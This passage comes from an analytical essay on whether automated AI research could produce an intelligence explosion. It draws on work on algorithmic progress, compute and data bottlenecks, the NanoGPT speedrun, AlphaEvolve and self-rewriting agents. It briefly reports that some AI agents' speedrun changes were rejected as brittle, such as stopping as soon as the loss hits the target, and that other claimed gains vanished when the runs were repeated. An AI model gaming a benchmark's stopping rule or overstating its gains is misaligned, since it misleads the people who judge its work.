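*On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) models what happens when a language model trains on a mixture of fresh data from the world and its own text. Zenil originally argued that the model loses variety and drifts from the truth as the share of fresh data approaches zero.

The loss of variety comes from finite samples. Suppose one in every 10,000 texts a model writes mentions a rare fact. If its successor trains on 1,000 of the model's texts, there is about a 90% chance that none of them contains the fact. Without an outside source, later versions have no reliable way to recover it. Zenil adds that a model cannot gain information about the world merely by processing its own output.

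A revised version of the paper withdraws two claims as too strong. A model that imitated its own output perfectly would stay the same rather than get worse. Outside data can also be enough even if its share shrinks toward zero. In the idealised version of the mathematical model, each round of training removes a fraction of the error equal to the share of outside data. If that share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds.

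Zenil also ran a small experiment with 48 hidden programs that generated sequences of bits. Each system received the beginning of a sequence and predicted the rest. A system that trained only on its own predictions stayed at about 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. One that could check randomly chosen predictions against the true sequence reached 99%, and one that chose which predictions to check reached 100%. All three agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so this agreement did not show whether a system had improved.

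The experiment supports a narrow version of the claim, that a closed loop that trains on its own unchecked output cannot keep getting better at describing the world. AI research usually has outside checks. Researchers can time a kernel to see whether it is faster, and do a training run to see whether a new method reaches the same performance with less compute. Zenil excludes cases where a formal program can determine the right answer, but argues that open-ended reasoning has no perfect check.

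In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) similarly found that gains were larger when the check was stronger. Formal proof checkers were the strongest checks, and a model's opinion of its own work was the weakest. Nearly all the papers studied systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, so the survey is better evidence of what makes today's methods work than of how far they could eventually go.

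### Whether a distant ceiling matters soon

None of the mathematical results shows how far AI is from its ceiling, so any claim that the ceiling is near or distant depends on rough estimates like Forethought's. Even the lowest estimate leaves room for a millionfold gain, which would take nearly 13 years at the threefold yearly improvement that Ho and colleagues measured for pre-training. AI systems could reach the ceiling within a few years only if progress first accelerated enormously.

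A finite supply can therefore still allow a large acceleration. Forethought cites an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI system, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Even if only a thousandfold improvement remained, that would still exceed the entire 700-fold gain since 2019.

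The overall ceiling is thus unlikely to slow AI progress in the next few years. Limits on individual parts of the process could slow it much sooner. So could a fall in r, especially if the remaining improvements require experiments or data that AI systems cannot get.

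## Whether new improvements depend on more compute and data

AI researchers have kept finding ways to train models with less compute for more than a decade. Over the same period, Cunningham and colleagues note, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Earlier discoveries may have kept up the supply of improvements by opening the way to later ones. But growing compute and data could also have kept it up, by making new improvements possible or old ones more valuable. If so, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could soon run short of useful improvements.

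### Taking a modern model apart

Ho and colleagues' estimate of nearly threefold progress a year compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which discoveries produced this gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform equally well. It needed 1.17 times as much with an older activation function, the rule that sets each artificial neuron's output, and 1.44 times as much with an older way of representing word order.

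At this small scale, all the changes they tested together gave less than a tenfold gain, even including the switch to the transformer. Adding published estimates for changes they could not easily test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold.

The separate gains also overlapped. Measured one at a time, four later changes to the transformer appeared to reduce the compute needed by a combined factor of about 3.5. When the researchers undid all four at once, the model needed only 1.3 times as much compute. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying the gains reported for individual discoveries can therefore greatly overstate total progress.

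### Two discoveries that gained value with scale

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the missing progress by two discoveries that save more compute in larger training runs. One is the transformer itself. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language network, at a range of sizes. For both designs, the part of the error that training can remove falls as a power of compute:

LSTM error ∝ compute^(−0.067)

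transformer error ∝ compute^(−0.089)

When a transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.089/0.067), or about 21 times as much, to match it. Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's advantage. On these curves, the advantage is about 6-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations, 30-fold at 10^17 and 1,300-fold at about 10^22, the training compute that the study uses for 2023.

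Part of the 1,300-fold figure comes from the other discovery, a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Under a rule from 2020, 100 times as much compute called for a model about 29 times as large and about 3.5 times as much text. A rule from 2022 recommends a model about 8 times as large and about 12 times as much text. In large runs, the old rule moves further from the best balance as compute grows, so correcting it saves more compute. By 2023 the saving was 3.7-fold.

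The remaining changes bring the total gain at the 2023 budget to 3,360-fold. The two discoveries account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale, the usual scale for gains that multiply. The total is equivalent to 2.1-fold a year, compared with just under 1.5-fold a year for small models, whose total gain is 76-fold. If research effort tripled every year, r would be about 0.7 at the 2023 budget and 0.4 for small models.

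The result weakens the case for renewal, because efficiency can rise for years without many new discoveries. In one of the study's examples, a series of ever larger transformers gains about 63% a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs. Compared with a simpler kind of transformer, the same series has a constant twofold advantage, so it shows no yearly gain. Someone who used only the LSTM comparison would conclude that laboratories were innovating steadily, when they were only applying an old idea at greater scale.

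The exact figures are much less certain. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total from 3,360-fold to anywhere between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. LSTMs might also do better if researchers spent years learning how to scale them, as they have with transformers.

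The study could also understate how much progress depends on scale. It counts mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates, 7-fold and 20-fold, which both rise with compute. It also suggests that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, may depend on scale, because a model too weak to succeed at all has nothing to learn from.

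### When better algorithms need more chips

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives an extreme version of this dependence:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, T is training compute, and "min" means the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | Capability if T = 100 | Capability if T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
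| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000 or beyond, has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. If A is at 1,000 and T then rises to 1,000, capability increases a hundredfold without any new discovery.

In this model, AI systems could keep finding better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips without becoming more capable, even if r were very high. Real algorithms depend less on scale than this, since small models have also improved. But even a weaker dependence undermines the 15% threshold for acceleration, which assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling compute.

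Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for the slow past progress of small models. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well at large scale and little reason to look for others. If compute stopped growing, they might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as university groups already do to some extent. The slow past progress would then be weak evidence of how much researchers could improve small models if they tried.

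Researchers can't separate these explanations from the historical record alone, because compute was growing throughout. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every 7, if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer, and a laboratory can't expect regular discoveries of that size.

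Forethought adds that dependence on scale could make a future acceleration more likely. If each increase in compute makes new improvements possible, AI systems that start with much larger training runs might find far more of them than past researchers did. This is possible, but nobody knows how many improvements exist at untried scales.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

A fixed stock of chips also limits how many experiments researchers can run. AI systems might make up for this by thinking harder about which experiments to run, or by learning more from small ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studies this using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which firms raise compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, thinking can largely replace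 compute in research. If it is below 1, extra thinking soon achieves little without extra compute.

The table shows what happens to research effort in their equation when labour grows and compute stays the same, giving the two equal weight.

| Labour (start = 1) | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 266 |

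If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the standard research equation. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and progress on fixed chips can keep accelerating only if the exponent b is negative, which would require strong renewal. Whitfill and Wu think a negative b is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI.

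To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations of staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one firm in one year. They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they treated compute itself as the input to research, σ was 2.58, which implies that thinking could easily replace compute. When they treated the number of experiments near the size of the largest models as the input, σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more large experiments.

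A simplified example shows how the same events can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same, and the largest training runs become 100 times as big. Each firm responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. Measured in compute, a tenfold change in relative prices has led to a hundredfold change in use, so σ is 2. But each large experiment now costs ten times as much, and firms still run as many per employee as before, so σ is 0 when measured in experiments.

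The data cannot show which measure is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute. Based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, which makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. If the ratio of research to training compute also changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong.

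Whitfill and Wu found similar results when they left out certain years or studied DeepMind alone. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell below the threshold, to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, although in their model it would rule out an explosion unless renewal is strong.

The compute needed to find new improvements depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a laboratory can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. An idea that looks modest in a small run could still be very valuable at full scale, and a laboratory that tests at only one small size would miss it. Testing at several small sizes can help reveal such ideas. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage in three days of final experiments on eight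 chips, although they already knew which design to test. An AI system looking for the next transformer would have to test many ideas this way, most of which would fail.

### How much progress came from better data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count any gain that extra compute cannot explain, so they include gains from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for much of the total. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that performs far better than 2023's Llama 2 despite a nearly identical design. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of artificial text about mathematics, code and other subjects that benchmarks test.

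Qwen3 also had more training data, so the comparison does not isolate data quality. Millidge says he presents no detailed evidence. He proposes an experiment to train old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

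This supports Millidge for small models, but the two gains overlap. Together they came to about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. The balance could also differ for frontier models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, and some changes to model design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible.

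The result is compatible with the transformer being important. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict one fixed collection of text, which hides most of the benefit of better data. Patel and Han's oldest recipe was already a transformer, so they could not measure the gain from inventing it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that earlier estimates mostly ignored both data quality and dependence on scale.

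These gains from data are limited if they come from selecting better text from a fixed archive. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested came from the same archive of web pages, with later ones selected more carefully. Ryan Greenblatt, whom they cite, notes that automated researchers could do much of this work by filtering the text in different ways and testing the results. That could speed up progress at first but would also use up this source of improvements sooner.

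### Whether AI can make the data it needs

Some critics expect a shortage of data to slow automated research before it can accelerate. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, former GovAI researcher Tom Reed argues that much of what an AI researcher needs to know has never been written down. This includes how to judge which ideas are promising, coordinate many projects and run enormous computing clusters. Companies could record experts at work, but Reed thinks they would need months of recordings and more time to learn how to use them.

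Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. He says a shortage of human experts already limits this work. Building tasks that teach models to resist malicious instructions, for example, takes people who are good at attacking AI systems, and there are few of them.

The usual reply is that AI can make its own data wherever it can easily check answers. It can write many mathematics problems, attempt them and keep only the solutions that pass a check. It can do the same with code, which makes up much of AI research. But this works less well for choosing a research direction, because the result may take months and a lot of compute.

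Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that data would slow AI down in two ways. First, companies can now improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their skills, but once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Second, AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs. When they invent a new method, no such material will exist for it, and they may be worse at using the new method than the old ones.

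Forethought argues that neither problem would prevent acceleration, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so the steps still get shorter. This is correct if the slowdown stays constant. But if it grew so that the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long, each would last 18 months and there would be no acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant slowdown but no measurements.

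Forethought considers dependence on training compute more serious. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute fixed, r would also halve, which Forethought says could very plausibly block an explosion. Its earlier range for r of 0.5 to 2 would become 0.25 to 1, which does not exceed the threshold at any point. The halved range may be too low, because Forethought had already lowered the earlier one to allow for fixed hardware, and the two corrections may partly overlap.

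### Findings that would show the supply drying up

If the same researchers and AI systems found few improvements at a fixed scale, then many more as soon as they could train larger models, growing compute would probably be the source of the new opportunities. A slowdown after compute stopped growing would not be enough to show this, because ordinary diminishing returns would also slow progress.

The slowdown would also have to persist when researchers were looking for methods suited to a fixed budget. Otherwise, they might have missed such methods because they were not looking for them, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Proposed experiments that hold compute fixed could test this. Laboratories could also compare teams that receive more AI labour, more chips, or both. If extra AI labour helped only the teams with extra chips, it could not replace the compute needed for experiments.

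If AI systems improved much faster at tasks that a program can score than at the rest of research, that would suggest that further progress depends on more human data. For example, systems trained on their own exercises might keep getting better at speeding up code but stop getting better at choosing research directions. If they improved at both, and kept finding better training methods on the same chips, that would be good evidence that discoveries can renew the supply of improvement opportunities without more compute or human data.

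## What the record of one heavily optimised training program shows

The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to such a test, because its rules fix the chips and the training text while contestants look for better methods. Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and whoever reaches a set standard in the least time holds the record. The speedrun is also probably the most detailed public history of improvements to a single AI program. Contestants publish the code for each new record, so anyone can see what changed.

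The target is a loss of 3.28 on text the model has not seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and a model with a loss of 3.28 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. The project's rules, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, let contestants change almost anything except the stream of text. Contestants must run the program enough times to show that it didn't reach the target by luck.

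### From 45 minutes to under 80 seconds

The first program took 45 minutes in May 2024, and contestants had cut the time to three minutes by January 2025. The table lists some of the steps.

| Record | Date | Minutes | Main change | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | Better learning rate and a newer way of representing word order | 30% |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | Muon, a new method for updating weights | 21% |
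| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | Several newer features of model design | 32% |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.0 | FlexAttention, a library for deciding which earlier text each token draws on | 30% |
| 20 | January 2025 | 3.0 | A bundle of small changes | 5% |

Nearly all of this 15-fold gain came from learning more from each piece of text. By early 2025 the program needed 0.73 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, and it processed them only slightly faster than the original did.

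The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, after which it fell 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from those months, none of which saved more than about four seconds. The earlier stall therefore did not mean that improvements had run out. Volunteers do the work, so a stall may only mean that few of them were trying.

By April 2026 contestants had set 82 records and made training 33 times as fast, which puts the time at about 82 seconds. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that an automated system from the company Recursive cut the time further in June, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. According to BestHub, this closed 18% of the gap to the hardware limit, which would put that limit at about 67 seconds. The limit presumably applies only to programs that do roughly the same calculations as today's, since a method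 that needed fewer could finish sooner on the same chips.

### Whether each gain takes more work than the last

If contestants are using up the easy improvements, each 1% gain should take more hours of work than the one before. METR estimated these hours in a July 2026 study. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model read the code and discussion behind every record and estimate the effort. The model's estimates were too low for the six known cases, so METR scaled them all up. Its final estimate was about 16 hours for each recent 1% gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

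A 33-fold speedup amounts to about 350 successive gains of 1%, because the natural logarithm of 33 is 3.5. At 16 hours each, these gains would have taken 5,600 hours. METR puts the total at only about 1,650 hours, because the early gains took much less work. Before record 19, a 1% gain took about 1.3 hours of work, which cost about $200. The table uses these rates to split the total.

| Records | Speedup | Number of 1% gains | Hours per gain | Total hours |
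|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 19 | 14-fold | 266 | 1.3 | 350 |
| 20 to 82 | 2.3-fold | 84 | 16 | 1,350 |

Around record 19, the resources needed for a 1% gain rose about twelvefold, probably because the ideas started coming from different sources. In April 2026 METR sorted the first 77 records by whether contestants had imported the idea directly from a paper or library, adapted it, or invented it. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and invented ones 1.6 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of later records were inventions.

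An idea imported from existing papers or libraries takes contestants about two hours of work per 1% gain, and one they invent takes about eight times as long. They seem to have used up most of the published ideas that were easy to import and then had to think of their own. This is a clear case of depletion, but the figures exaggerate it because the two hours exclude the work of the people who wrote the papers and libraries. Part of the extra time for invented ideas is research that other people had already done for the imported ones.

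After record 19, the work needed for a 1% gain stopped rising and stayed about the same while training time fell from about three minutes to one and a half. In the standard research equation, this means b is close to zero, so a fixed group of researchers could keep efficiency growing exponentially. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Fitting the equation to the whole record, with a = 1, gives a b of about 1.8 and a return to research, r, of only about 0.5. The estimate of r therefore depends heavily on whether the early period of importing is included. The later period is a better guide to research at the frontier, where there are fewer published answers to copy, but it covers only one doubling of efficiency.

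The evidence that the effort required stayed constant is also weak. The AI model's estimates were based mainly on changes that had worked, but the contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. If later records took more failed attempts, the estimates would largely miss the increase. For record 46, the model estimated about 7 hours, but the contributor remembered spending 40, much of it on reading. Another contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking about and discussing the contest, which METR did not count. Spread over his 18 records, that time adds about 28 hours to each.

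Both contributors said that experience had not made improvements quicker to find, because their tools and intuition had got better but fewer good ideas were left. The time needed to find each improvement can therefore stay constant even as good ideas become scarcer, if the people searching are improving at about the same rate. New records have also brought smaller gains, cutting training time by an average of about 14% up to record 19 and about 1.3% since then.

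### Improvements that led to others

Several records would have been impossible without an earlier one. A week after contestants introduced Muon, they refined it and saved another 10%, and a week after that they saved 14% by spreading its extra calculations across the chips. Together, these two steps saved slightly more than Muon's original 21%. The second mostly removed overhead that Muon had added, so it shows that Muon was more useful than it first appeared, not that it had created a new opportunity for improvement.

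Muon also built on earlier work. Its developers took a central mathematical step from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse and worked out many of the details in a separate speed contest for image recognition. Contestants have since invented several variants of Muon.

U-Net skip connections, which saved 8% together with a change in learning rate, are an example of the recombination that Weitzman described. They pass information from early layers of the network directly to matching later ones, a pattern that contestants borrowed from a network for analysing images. In record 14, a contestant added value embeddings, which feed extra information about each token into several layers. Arranging these embeddings in the U-Net pattern in record 15, along with some faster code, saved another 10%. Records 16 and 17 included further refinements to the embeddings.

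Outside tools had similar effects. METR attributes the 30% gain from FlexAttention essentially to switching to a newly released library. The library also made it practical to vary the attention window, which is how much of the preceding text the model uses. In the next record, a contestant gradually widened this window during training, which saved another 7%.

These examples show that some improvements create new opportunities, but not how many. Most records combine several changes, and nobody has counted how many later improvements each change made possible on average. The effort needed for further improvement has been steady since record 19, which is consistent with new opportunities appearing about as fast as contestants used up old ones, though better tools and intuition could also explain it.

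### What AI agents have added

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* gave AI agents the code for one record and asked them to reproduce the next. In 2025 the agents struggled even with hints describing the improvement. By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI system alongside a person. One of these systems, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow to moderate, but gives many recent human contributions the same rating. It is unclear how much people directed the systems, or how many attempts failed.

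METR's July study tested agents working alone. It builds on the measure that Cunningham and Shetty suggested and defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Like the apple-picking model, the study assumes that an agent's returns fall faster than a human's.

Six AI models started from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 chips for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make the program faster, but the gains disappeared when METR ran their versions again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made the program about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would make it about 4% faster.

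The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. If each run used its full budget, a 1% gain he would accept cost about $11,000 with Opus 4.8 and $20,000 with GPT-5.5, compared with $2,500 with humans. Opus 4.8's best change gave more of the training steps to the final stage. GPT-5.5 measured how long each step took, then rewrote the code that loads the text. The maintainer called this rewrite the "coolest one" of the changes and described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". He rejected some changes as too brittle, such as stopping as soon as the loss reaches the target.

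The horizons depend heavily on the uncertain cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | GPT-5.5's horizon | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' costs. A cheaper set-up would improve the comparison, but METR doubts it would raise the largest speedup the agents can find. *Prime Agent* (2026) offers some support for this doubt. It compared different supporting software for three AI models on another version of the contest, and the choice of software made little difference to the models' final records.

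It is less clear whether METR's agents had reached a plateau. Opus 4.8 made most of its gain in the first third of its budget. But METR found that the newer models kept gaining roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Returns per dollar therefore fell sharply, but the agents might still have found more improvements with a larger budget.

Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, ran agents on a version of the contest where contestants can change only the optimiser (the method for updating weights) and related settings. Contestants try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The Claude agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. Its best program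 relied on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had published. When Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, they made no progress.

Between rounds, people overtook the agents, who then built on the new human methods and moved ahead again. We would expect this if human discoveries bring more improvements within an agent's reach. It also means the agents' results partly measure how quickly people were supplying ideas.

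Newer models have done better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 AI models on the same version of the contest. The last column shows how much of the gap between the starting program and the human record each model closed.

| AI model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Length of run (days) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
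| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |

The final results are not directly comparable because the runs lasted different lengths of time, but the newer models were also ahead after 24 hours. Fable 5 doubled its first-day gain over the following week, so it did not quickly run out of improvements to find. The percentages imply that the human record had fallen to about 2,600 steps, well below the 2,990 that the agents beat in May.

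Given these results, METR's horizons are probably out of date, since its study included neither Opus 5 nor Fable 5. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts at lower cost on four other research tasks. The model's and experts' cost curves did not cross at any budget tested, so the expenditure horizon is not well defined for those tasks.

Some of the newer models' advantage could come from having already seen the solutions. METR originally started some agents from record 12, but discarded those runs because the models could name later records and apply them from memory. No model showed knowledge of records after 78. Developers can also train agents on the contest itself, as *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) does. An agent trained this way would do better on the speedrun than on an unfamiliar research problem. OpenAI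 and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do this.

### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

The contest's model has 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size, and the contest has only one fixed target. Some of the improvements have nevertheless proved useful elsewhere. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese language models, were trained with Muon. In October 2024 the contest's organisers applied the methods found by then to a model 12 times as large. It matched the largest version of GPT-2 on one test and cost $233 to train, compared with $576 for an earlier program.

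Andrej Karpathy later used many of the contest's improvements in nanochat, his own program for training language models. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that nanochat can now train a model that outperforms the original GPT-2 for about $73, roughly one six-hundredth of the 2019 cost. Cheaper hardware and improvements from other sources also contributed to that saving.

Other gains probably won't carry over. The organisers expect some of the methods to fail at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. The maintainer considered the agents' changes less useful for other models than typical human changes, because many of the agents' changes only tune settings for this program. Prime Intellect also says in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* that it has no strong conviction that methods from this kind of contest would scale or be useful in real training.

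The contest could also understate the supply of improvements. Its fixed size gives contestants no reason to look for methods that help only in large training runs, and such methods account for much of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Compute was not the main constraint on the search. The two contributors METR interviewed each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". Compute could be the main constraint for a laboratory that has to test its ideas in very large runs.

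## What AI systems find when they search for improvements themselves

In the NanoGPT speedrun, Prime Intellect's agents needed new human records to keep improving. Other AI systems search for improvements with less human help, and some rewrite parts of their own code. Their gains may level off, and a stronger model may or may not get past that point. Recursive self-improvement also depends on whether the gains make a system better at finding further improvements.

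### Programs that ran out of steam

Lenat's self-modifying program EURISKO stopped improving after some early gains, as had his earlier program AM, which looked for interesting mathematical concepts. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of attempts to build programs that could keep improving themselves, all of which stalled at a disappointing level. Some researchers concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called the belief in it the bootstrap fallacy.

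Part of the problem was a trade-off in how strong to make a program's bias, meaning its built-in assumptions about which answers are worth trying. Every learning system needs such assumptions. Strong ones make learning fast but confine it to a narrow area, where the program easily gets stuck on a solution that no small change improves. Weak ones leave so many possibilities that the program fails on any problem of realistic size.

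Success also made the search harder. Suppose a 20-line program has ten possible changes per line, or 200 in all. Once it has grown to 200 lines, there are 2,000. If only five changes help in either case, finding one takes about 40 trials at first and about 400 later. Hall thinks a limit of this kind stopped AM, EURISKO and genetic programming, which breeds programs through random variation and selection.

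Hall nevertheless rejects the bootstrap fallacy. By the same reasoning, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. It didn't, so it must have had some way of narrowing its search as organisms became more complex. His main example is science. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others try different ones, and eventually somebody's assumptions fit the problem. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would need a community of AI systems, each as capable as a research scientist.

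The example of science is less reassuring than Hall suggests. Science has kept advancing, but the number of researchers has grown rapidly, so its record does not show that a community of fixed size could keep up the pace. Hall is right that the early programs lacked a way of guessing which changes were worth trying. Language models have learned a great deal about this from human-written code.

### Searching for faster code

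AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, combines such guesses with an evolutionary search. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, and a language model alters some of the better ones to make new candidates. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, scores each candidate, and the scores determine which programs the model works on next.

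Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several improvements to the company's own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made an important kernel for training Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of the process to shorten training substantially.

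The kernel still feeds back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, but the effect is small. Cunningham and colleagues' rule is that each doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a 1% saving adds less than a tenth of a point. It would take about 15 such savings to match the one-point difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. AlphaEvolve may help future research more by saving engineers' time, since optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

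AlphaEvolve's mathematical results show that it can find more than easy changes that nobody had bothered to make. On a set of more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in 20%. It also found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than the previous best method, from 1969, required. A computer can automatically score solutions to all these problems. Google DeepMind reports the final results but not how quickly the gains came, so they do not show whether progress had levelled off.

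Karpathy's experiment of about 700 trials, which he called autoresearch, shows the search itself more clearly. As Schmid explains in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, the agent could edit only one file and could not change the training data or the test. Each change stayed in the program only if it improved the result, and the agent read the history of earlier trials before choosing the next one.

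The 20 or so successful changes cut the time to train a model of GPT-2's ability by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of about 0.6% per change. One added a multiplier that Karpathy had left out of the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each piece of text draws on the others. He had already tuned the program carefully, so the agent was finding things an expert had missed. Schmid cautions that this was not a controlled study, and METR lists both autoresearch and AlphaEvolve as anecdotes.

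A second round cut the time again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Karpathy said in a Hacker News comment (2026) that he had told the agent to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun's code. The agent came back with more tuning and also with changes to the model's design, some of which helped. The second gain was nearly as large as the first, but the agent had been given a new source of human ideas in between, so it is impossible to tell whether the ideas it had drawn on before were running out.

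People had been making faster progress just before this. The leaderboard for nanochat, the program that the agent was improving, lists a training time of 3.04 hours in late January. That time fell by a third before autoresearch began, compared with 18% over the two automated rounds. Finding a better way to train a small model like GPT-2 also did not improve the far more capable model that was doing the searching.

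### Agents that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a real AI system, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, write and run code. It then repeats the following steps 80 times:

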